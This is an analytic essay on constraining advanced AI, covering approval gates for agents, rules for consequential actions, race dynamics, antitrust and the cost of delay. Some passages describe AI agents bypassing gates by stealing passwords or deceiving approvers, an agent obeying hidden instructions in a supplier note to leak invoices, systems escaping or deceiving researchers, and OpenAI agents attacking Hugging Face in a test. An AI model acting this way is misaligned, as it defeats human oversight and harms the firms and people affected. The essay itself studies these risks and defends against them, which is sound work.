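Approval gates slowed the strong agent proportionally more because it had so little other work to do. In the digital setting, they added about 41 units to its time, which was four times as long as the whole job had taken before. They added about 56 units to the ordinary agent's time, but this made its job only about 60% longer because it had already been spending most of its time on useless hypotheses. Luuk also points out that the strong agent leaves the time-consuming gates until last and then meets them all together, but the fixed delay is enough to explain most of the difference.

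If an AI agent can prepare a merger in an hour and a team of accountants needs a month, a week's wait for the board's approval adds only about a quarter to the accountants' total time but makes up nearly all of the agent's.

The simulation supports a narrower conclusion than Luuk draws from it. His gates only cause delay, since nobody in the model ever refuses permission, so an automatic hold of the same length would give identical results. The figures therefore leave out the main reason for asking a person, which is that they might refuse.

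The simulation results also don't show that gates work better than limits on intelligence. Replacing the strong agent with the ordinary one, without gates, raises the digital time from 10.5 to 90.3 units, while keeping the strong agent and adding ten gates raises it only to 51.5. Luuk prefers gates partly for reasons outside the simulation, such as that a less intelligent system would be less useful.

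The model also leaves out competing developers. A company that skipped the gates would finish in a fifth of the time, and Luuk acknowledges that commercial pressure will work against the gates. He assumes that the time for each test is fixed, though a clever agent might invent faster tests.

The model's most important assumption is that an agent can't bypass the gates, for example by stealing a password or deceiving the person in charge of one. To counter deception, Luuk proposes dividing authority between several people and confirming approvals through a separate channel, so that misleading one person isn't enough. He accepts that gates can't stop an agent that bypasses them and acts before anyone responds. He considers this typical of purely digital systems without a physical check, such as those that move money at machine speed. For these he recommends putting "physics in the loop", for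 example by requiring several people or a physical key.

### Deciding which actions need approval

If a company defines consequential actions too broadly, people have to approve trivial ones all day and may stop reading the requests. Too narrow a definition lets a dangerous action through without anyone seeing it.

The simplest rule requires approval for payments above a set amount, like the accounts agent's $10,000 limit. Software can apply it without assessing what a payment is for. But the agent could avoid the limit by paying a $45,000 bill in five instalments of $9,000. It could also change a supplier's bank details, which moves no money but redirects every later payment.

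Another rule depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important test, because the harm from a reversible error is limited to the effort of fixing it. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gives the example of an agent tidying a folder. Moving a file to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is reasonable, but permanently deleting it is riskier.

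A technical test of reversibility can miss an action's effects outside the computer. *Metis AI* (2026) describes digital actions whose legal, financial or reputational consequences nobody can undo. If the accounts agent wrongly tells a bank that the company can't pay its debts, it can send a correction a minute later, but the bank may already have frozen the company's credit. Reversing an action also requires someone to notice the mistake in time.

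Schulman's example of firing someone suggests a rule based on effects on people. Such a rule would catch actions that cost little money but matter a lot to someone, such as cancelling an employee's shifts. It is harder to automate, because the software has to predict who will be affected and how badly. It can also miss harm spread thinly over many people, such as a small overcharge on a million bills.

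Using several tests together catches more of the actions that need approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent should ask a person if it has too little confidence of success, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds its budget. The confidence test is the weakest, since an agent that is confidently wrong will pass it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that always blocks some actions, automatically allows some low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person, so an action nobody thought of when writing the rules still needs approval.

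*Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a person can't approve each action when a competent reviewer needs more time than there is to act. If a thief is emptying a company's account, the company's AI agent may have only seconds to freeze it. The company could let the agent freeze the account by itself but require a person's approval to reopen it, since a mistaken freeze is usually easier to undo than a theft.

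People also disagree about when an agent should ask. Pochampally had three computer science students label 156 situations according to whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three agreed on only 79. All ten AI models in the study asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging somebody else's proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of tasks by asking the user anything. The tasks differed from the judgements in several ways, so the study doesn't show what caused the drop.

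Written rules made a large difference. When a policy stated exactly when to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested on it chose correctly at least 97% of the time. This is a good reason for an approval requirement like Schulman's to spell out which actions count as consequential instead of letting the model decide. The result doesn't show that a more capable model with aims of its own would follow the rules.

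### Harm built from small steps

Checking one action at a time can miss harm that comes from several actions together. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on similarly structured tasks, in which the instruction and every screen are harmless on their own but harmful in combination.

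Hossain and colleagues propose a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and compares the proposed action with the user's original instructions. In their tests, it detected 89.2% of the 120 points at which an agent was about to break those instructions. Companies can deal with split payments more simply by limiting the total an agent may pay each supplier in a month.

Paying suppliers late is harder to catch. Suppose the accounts agent delays payments of $5,000 to each of a thousand small suppliers by 30 days. Each payment is below the $10,000 limit, and the company can end each delay by paying. But together the suppliers go without $5 million for a month, and some may be unable to pay their own staff. Requiring approval for payments wouldn't prevent this, because the harm comes from payments the agent doesn't make. The company would need a rule about inaction, such as requiring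 the director's approval to leave any bill unpaid after its due date.

A company can also give up control through a series of decisions that people approved. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extensive delegation could gradually erode people's influence without any single decisive event. A finance director might raise the amount an AI agent can pay without approval from $10,000 to $20,000 because it has made no mistakes, and to $50,000 a year later because she is busy. Each change could be sensible, and after a few years the agent might be making nearly all the company's payments without asking anyone.

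## The case against constraints

Some opponents of limits think the danger is imaginary. In September 2026 President Trump accused people who wanted to slow AI down of "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction and thinks Amodei is "deluded", as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Carlsmith asks such critics what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds about the risk.

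Other opponents accept that AI could be catastrophic. They argue that limits are the wrong tool, sacrifice too much or create dangers of their own.

### Weak systems and strong rivals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objected that limiting a system's intellect also makes it less useful. As Luuk summarises the argument, if a project severely stunts its own system, some other system will set off the intelligence explosion instead. For example, a company that keeps its accounts agent too weak to plan a takeover loses its help with harder work, and gets no protection from a stronger system that somebody else builds. On this argument, a limit can supplement alignment but can't replace it, because someone will eventually run a system without the limit, and what happens then will depend on that system's aims.

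Bostrom also doubted that withholding information from a superintelligence would make it safe, because it might work out a great deal from very little evidence. If so, filtering dangerous biology out of the training data might not be enough. Luuk replies that ideas about the physical world remain guesses until someone tests them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A very capable model that had never read any virology might still need a laboratory, and people can control access to laboratories.

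Luuk also argues against limiting intelligence itself. If AI improves itself quickly, operators can't reduce a running system's intelligence faster than the system increases it, so containment has to be in place beforehand. If AI improves slowly enough for operators to intervene, they also have time to restrict what it can do and what it knows, which Luuk prefers.

This is a good argument against relying on the ability to turn down a system that is already running. It is much weaker against a ceiling on training compute or a waiting period, because developers would have to obey those before any explosion began. The other half of the dilemma shows only that there would be time for alternatives, not that limits on intelligence would fail. Even Luuk accepts that approval gates can fail in purely digital settings, which is a reason to want a ceiling as well.

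Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that even a temporary limit can buy time for alignment. At each stage of AI development, people need enough time to ensure that the next stage won't destroy humanity. AI systems can do much of the alignment research, but they need time too. Carlsmith says that critics who oppose a major slowdown, while admitting that humanity's survival might require one, are in effect planning to die if it does.

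He wants people at least to build the ability to slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger. He disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical safety research to work on restraint.

The value of this time depends on how close researchers are to solving alignment, which nobody knows. Four more months could be decisive if they are nearly there but would make little difference if they need another ten years.

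### Testing and lawsuits instead of limits

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants companies to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. 龙's *黄仁勋发声* (2026) reports the reasons he gave in a talk at the All-In Summit. Huang described recursive self-improvement as a set of sensible engineering methods, including reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data. He said a company can use them internally as long as it evaluates and tests the product before release. He also listed predictions he considers wrong, including that AI would replace radiologists within five years and that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release.

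Huang does accept one restriction. He told the interviewer Ezra Klein that AI companies should not ship models they can't control, and he supports outside auditors, as Dina reported in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026).

The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confidently predicted dates, but they don't show that developers can control stronger systems. Testing a product before release may be too late, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Nvidia also has a financial interest here, because a ceiling on computation would restrict the chips it sells.

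David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than government approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. He also said fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

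According to *Superintelligence 13*, the economist Robin Hanson has long thought it matters less whether AI systems share our values than whether they belong to the same social institutions as we do. He thinks those institutions are also why people trust their neighbours.

Legal liability works for harm that a court can value in money. If an AI agent handling a firm's accounts cheated suppliers, they could sue the company that made it. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, however many people it endangers, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a case. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does least to deter the disasters that advocates of limits fear most.

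### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2026) has since made a different argument, about the harm of waiting, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured diseases and reversed ageing could save many of them. At that rate, about 21 million people would die during the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period.

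Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400. That is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when:

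(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. But most people who want to slow AI down would eventually build it, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. On his assumptions, people's expected remaining years after choosing a wait of t years are:

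40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − risk at launch) × 1,400

The first part is the time people can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400. Suppose the risk is 20% today and halves every year.

| Wait | Chance of dying during the wait | Risk at launch | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 1,120 |
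| 1 year | 2.5% | 10% | 1,230 |
| 2.6 years | 6.3% | 3.3% | 1,271 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 0.6% | 1,232 |
| 10 years | 22.1% | 0.02% | 1,099 |

Delaying launch is worthwhile as long as another year reduces the risk of disaster by more than the chance of dying in that year, about 2.5%. The first year cuts the risk by ten percentage points, but the third cuts it by only 2.5. The best wait is about 2.6 years, which adds some 150 years to life expectancy compared with launching immediately, but waiting ten years is worse than not waiting.

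A delay can therefore be worthwhile even if people care only about living longer. In this example, the 126-day delay would add about 50 years to life expectancy. If the risk fell by only 10% a year, the same delay would add less than one year, and the best delay would be eight months.

If safety research reduced the risk by only 1% a year, Bostrom's assumptions would favour launching immediately at any risk up to about 69%, because too many people would die before the launch became much safer. This result is strange enough to be a reason to examine the assumptions more closely.

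The best wait depends heavily on the assumption that success would give people 1,400 years of life. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months with 1,400 years, but nearly eleven years if success would give people 60 years instead of 40. Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do for human lifespans, how likely it is to kill everyone, or how quickly research would reduce that risk.

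Bostrom's calculation also deliberately leaves out people not yet born, and he says that choosing the best date would require weighing other considerations. Extinction would prevent all future lives, so counting them usually favours more caution. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people should accept a higher risk.

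In Bostrom's model, old and sick people should generally want AI launched earlier, because they are more likely to die while they wait. Haggstrom, aged 58, rejects Bostrom's conclusion in *Full speed ahead*. He calls speeding up AI in present circumstances abhorrent, and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom imagines a case in which people expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He doubts that weaker AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. Still, a ceiling that allowed specialised medical AI would preserve some of the benefits that its opponents fear losing.

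### Building quickly and launching slowly

Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being prepared to pause before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest when people have the actual system to study and can use it to help. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. If developers could build it immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than if they had taken five years to build it and launched it at once.

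This argument against a ceiling is strong only if developers can keep a finished system under control. During the pause, someone might steal the system, or it might escape or learn to deceive the researchers studying it. If developers found it hard to contain, they would have been safer with a weaker system, even if they learned less from it. The plan also assumes that a company would leave an extremely valuable product unused for more than a year.

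### Who gets to set the limit

A limit gives power to the people who set it and to anyone it exempts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A speed limit agreed among the leading companies may also protect their lead. Karpf objects to who would be in charge, so his argument doesn't count against rules made by a government.

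Carlsmith supports restraint, but his main worries about international limits are that many versions would concentrate power and that some would unwisely give ground to authoritarian states. The danger of concentration grows if a limit allows safety research and approved uses to continue, because somebody then has to decide who may work with the strongest systems, and the people chosen will have abilities that nobody else has.

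*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that exempting national security from limits on AI could push the work from civilian companies into the military, with more attention to destructive uses and less democratic oversight. Such an exemption might also help someone stage a coup. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a powerful system of surveillance. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, for example, would monitor both chips and researchers. A pause intended to be temporary might also become permanent.

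A race could also concentrate power, if one company or country won it and had the only superintelligence. Opponents of limits therefore need to show that a limit would concentrate power more than the race would. Whether it would depends on how many developers could keep up without a limit, and on who would control enforcement.

Some limits need much less authority than others. The leading developer can slow down on its own and use its lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". No regulator has to enforce this, and the slowdown ends once a competitor catches up. But the leading American companies are only a few months apart, so a developer that wants to stay ahead can't gain much time this way.

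### The jump when a limit ends

If a government freezes the size of training runs, companies may keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods. AI could then improve suddenly when the freeze ends. People who study AI call this unused potential an overhang. Bostrom thinks such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

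Suppose a freeze lasts two years, during which computing power grows 2.8-fold a year, the rate in the AI Futures Project's model, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. The effective computation available for training would then grow about 8.4-fold a year, so when the freeze ended, a company could train a model with about 70 times as much as before.

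This estimate is probably too high, because a company that can't train larger models has less reason to buy chips, and researchers may need large experiments to find better methods. Nobody knows how much progress would continue during a freeze, and that matters more to this argument than the length of the freeze alone.

Regulators could reduce the jump by raising the ceiling gradually. Eight increases of 70%, one every three months, would raise it about 70-fold over two years. Chips and methods would improve in that time, so the ceiling would have to keep rising afterwards. Developers could test each new generation of models before training the next, but only if regulators resisted pressure to remove the ceiling all at once.

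Lifting a research compute cap could also cause a jump, though a smaller one. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that returned its research share from 19% to 64% would immediately have more than three times as much computing for research. Customers would have used more AI while the cap was in place, so society would at least have had some practice with it. Removing a thinking limit could have an even quicker effect, because the company could let an existing model think for longer without training a new one.

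Governments could also prevent an overhang by restricting chip production and, as Scher and colleagues propose, research into better methods. But these measures require more inspectors and more control over scientists' work, which increases the danger of concentrated power. If governments restricted neither and the pause lasted long enough, people might be able to run dangerous models on ordinary computers. Bostrom warns that nobody could then govern the technology.

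## Whether limits can survive competition

Most limits on AI make it slower or less useful. The objection from competition is that such a limit cannot last, because a developer will either drop it to keep up or keep it and fall behind rivals without one, so that it no longer restrains the strongest systems. For example, a firm selling an accounts agent that quizzes the finance director before every large payment might lose its customers to a firm whose agent needs only a click for approval.

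The objection is weak where a limit benefits the company that adopts it. A company that makes its agent ask before paying an unfamiliar bank account loses a few minutes but avoids some fraud, so it has its own reasons to keep the rule. The objection is much stronger where the developer bears the burden of a limit and everyone shares the benefit, such as a lower risk of catastrophe.

### Two developers

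Suppose two developers are trying to build the first very powerful AI system, and each can either keep to a safety limit or race. Coming first is worth 100 to a developer. Coming second is worth 20, because the second developer still benefits somewhat from its rival's system. A disaster leaves both with nothing.

If both developers keep to the limit, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of coming first, for an average payoff of 60. A developer that races against a rival who holds back always comes first, but its system may cause a disaster. If both race, each again has an even chance of coming first, and the risk of disaster is the same as when only one races. The table gives one developer's expected payoff under two beliefs about that risk.

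| What the developers do | Payoff if racing has a 10% risk of disaster | Payoff if racing has a 50% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the limit | 60 | 60 |
| This one races, its rival keeps to the limit | 90 | 50 |
| This one keeps to the limit, its rival races | 18 | 10 |
| Both race | 54 | 30 |

At a 10% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 54 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. Each would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, even if certain that the other would keep it, so such promises are worth little without someone who can punish cheating.

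At a 50% risk, the two developers are in an assurance game. Neither wants to race if the other holds back, since holding back is then worth 60 and racing 50. But if the other races, holding back only guarantees second place. With these numbers, each developer should therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If the risk were 80%, a one-in-six chance that the rival would hold back would be enough.

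The game changes at a risk of 40%, when racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 60. This threshold depends on how much a developer minds coming second. It would be 10% if coming second were worth 80 and 50% if coming second were worth nothing, so a developer that dreads its rival's success will accept a much higher risk to prevent it.

For limits to survive competition between two developers, both have to believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 50% and knows that the other puts it at 10%, the first can expect the other to race, so it will race too. Evidence that convinces only the more cautious developer may therefore not change what either one does.

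In 2026, employees of AI companies signed a petition for international pacing, which cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped to shape the wording, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. The petition doesn't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would keep racing even if its rivals held back. Companies that would hold back if their rivals did would also be better off with an enforced agreement than with a race.

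### Why more teams and more knowledge can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

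A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

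s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions but is then more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, µ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins, and e is how strongly each team objects to a rival winning. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

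Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. The formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race in which teams can move faster by skipping precautions. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it can't win otherwise. When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, which measures how much the teams mind a rival winning. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader takes only 30% of full precautions, because taking more would tempt the second team to overtake it by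 taking risks. A smaller lead means fewer precautions, so close races are the most dangerous.

As an exception, extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in determining who wins. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

In all three versions the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions. Cutting safety therefore adds danger without changing who wins, and the leader would still win under a rule that bound every team. This is a good argument for binding limits, but it depends on a simple model in which the winner takes everything and the teams can't make agreements.

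The result about information counts against proposals that would make developers report their capabilities, if those reports reached their rivals. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach any agreement. Developers could reduce this problem by proving that they obey a limit without disclosing how strong their next model is.

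Amodei thinks competition can also make developers safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. He admits the approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, which does more harm than good if even the best company's precautions are inadequate.

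### How much delay a lead can pay for

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The closed laboratories' lead may be longer if unreleased models are included, because companies don't release every model they build.

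Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day waiting period to cause a four-month delay. That would more than use up the three-month gap if Chinese developers kept their present speed, but those developers might slow down too, since they learn partly by copying American models. Parrack argues that the American lead is largely an illusion because rivals could erase much of it overnight by stealing a model's weights or the methods behind it. A slower pace would give companies time to improve their security.

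Parrack puts more weight on chips. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The company could use some of that advantage for safety.

Suppose an American company and its Chinese rival both use 64% of their computing for capability research, and the American company cuts its share to 19%, as in Larsen and Dean's example. It would still have about 4% more research computing than its rival. With the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean prefer, it would have about 18% less. On these assumptions, a cap of nearly 20% would let an American company keep its lead even if China did nothing to slow down. This estimate would be too optimistic if China pooled the computing of several companies while American companies continued to compete, or if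 export controls failed and China obtained many more chips.

Pacing may also slow a company less than it seems, because accidents cause delays too. Parrack points out that forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A company that went more slowly and had fewer accidents might finish at about the same time as a faster one.

### The dispute over China

Amodei thinks the United States can slow AI development without losing its lead. His September essay says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work, and he wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of chips while governments negotiate. In May, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial advantage in computing power, so their main task is to avoid wasting it.

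The AI Futures Project thinks this would provide far too little time. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, he thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing, while their government tried to slow China down.

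These positions differ mainly over how long safety research needs. Both accept that the United States could delay briefly on its own. But the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is four to eight times as long as the gap Raschka measured. A delay that long would require the advantage in chips to last or China to slow down too. If Lifland is right about how long the research needs, even the advantage in chips would probably not be enough.

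Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how much a lead in AI matters. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

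The answers to his questions affect how much risk a country should accept. In the two-developer example, a government that thought a Chinese victory was as bad as a disaster would prefer racing at any risk below 50%. If it thought it would still get 80% of the benefits of winning if China won, it would prefer mutual restraint at any risk above 10%.

### Companies, governments and antitrust law

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave different answers about who should decide the pace of AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports both. OpenAI said the decision "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments should make the rules. A day later, Anthropic proposed that the top AI companies develop a way to pause together and check that rivals had stopped.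 Otherwise, it argued, the "least cautious" developers could catch up.

OpenAI has the stronger argument about legitimacy, but its position let it continue at full speed until governments acted. Anthropic's proposal could start sooner, but an agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day they appeared. The subscribers say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

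*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They say a competitive market allows for responsible development. That is doubtful if the market is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing no matter what the others do.

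Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that they didn't need to wait for one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts discussed whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from antitrust agencies would help. For example, the Justice Department could review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it intended to challenge it. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

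Another expert doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The precedent is a serious problem for an agreement meant to make progress slower than it would be under competition. Joint work on safety tests is probably easier to defend. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

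An antitrust exemption also has powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics outside government agree, with Hanley and Rao (2026) calling the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

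A law that imposes a limit, as SB 27 would in California, avoids most of this difficulty because companies can obey it without making any agreement with each other. It also addresses the suspicion that the leading companies want to set rules for their own benefit, although they may still lobby over the details.

### How governments could lose the option

Governments may wait to limit AI until the danger is clearer, and by then it may be too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI even if they wanted to. It classifies five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

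Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that governments would use a ceiling on training compute like the one in Scher and colleagues' agreement. At present they would know where to look, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. That could change as chips spread to more owners and countries. A government that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand.

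Better methods would be harder to reverse, because researchers would still know them. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, it would take 10^24 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would start their ban, in about four years at the slower rate and in less than 14 months at the faster one. Barnett thinks governments could no longer control AI through computing power if a dangerous model could eventually be trained on one consumer chip.

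A dangerous model would also be almost impossible to eliminate once it had been created. Training one might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a country deleted every copy it had, it might be unable to prove this to its rivals, which would give them a reason to keep theirs.

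Some of the reversible losses are political. AI companies might gain enough influence to block restrictions, or states might refuse to let inspectors in. Barnett thinks the public's dependence on AI would be difficult but not impossible to reverse. He recommends that governments act early to keep their options open, because perhaps nobody will recognise the point of no return when it comes.

His argument supports tracking chips and preparing inspections now, even for governments that don't yet want a ceiling. But there may be less time than he assumes. Barnett would let people keep using existing models because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous, but he also counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor. If Amodei is right that AI is already the main reason AI progress is speeding up, some existing models may be close to meeting that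 definition.

### Which limits a developer can adopt alone

The limits differ greatly in how much they cost an adopter whose rivals do nothing.

| Limit | Main cost to the adopter | Can one developer or company adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing particular abilities | A little extra computation and some legitimate uses | Yes |
| Approval gate | A delay at each gate | Yes, while gates are few |
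| Thinking limit | Slower or worse answers | Yes, for work that isn't urgent |
| Waiting period | No help from the newest model with research during the wait | Yes, if it is short |
| Research compute cap | Much slower research | Only with a large lead in computing power |
| Capability cap | No models above the ceiling | Yes, but it gives up the lead |

Filtering knowledge of pathogens out of the training data is probably the limit that costs a developer least, since few customers need that knowledge. But it protects people only from misuse of the filtered model, and a terrorist can choose a different one. One developer's filtering therefore helps most when its models are much more capable than any unfiltered model.

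A company that uses an approval gate gets much of the benefit itself, because the gate protects its money and reputation. But the disadvantage of waiting for approval grows as agents get faster, as Luuk's simulation showed. A firm that competes on speed, such as a high-frequency trader, would be under far more pressure than an accounts office to remove its gates or any limit on how fast its system thinks.

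Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period unilaterally. A developer can use a short wait to find out whether rivals will follow, and it loses only a few weeks if they don't. A 60-day wait is much harder to maintain alone when the nearest competitor is a few months behind. The disadvantage of waiting would also grow just when the wait became most useful, because a rival that immediately used a new model that was much better at research would get further ahead.

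A company that capped the computing it used for research might earn more at first, because more of its computing would serve customers. It would lose those customers later if its rivals kept researching at full speed and produced better models. Investors who looked only at the next year's revenue might like the cap, but a company that expected to fall behind its rivals would not.

A capability cap has the least effect when only one developer adopts it because, as Bostrom objected, somebody else would build the stronger system. A national ceiling would have the same weakness if other countries could build what it forbade. This is why Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the agreement together.

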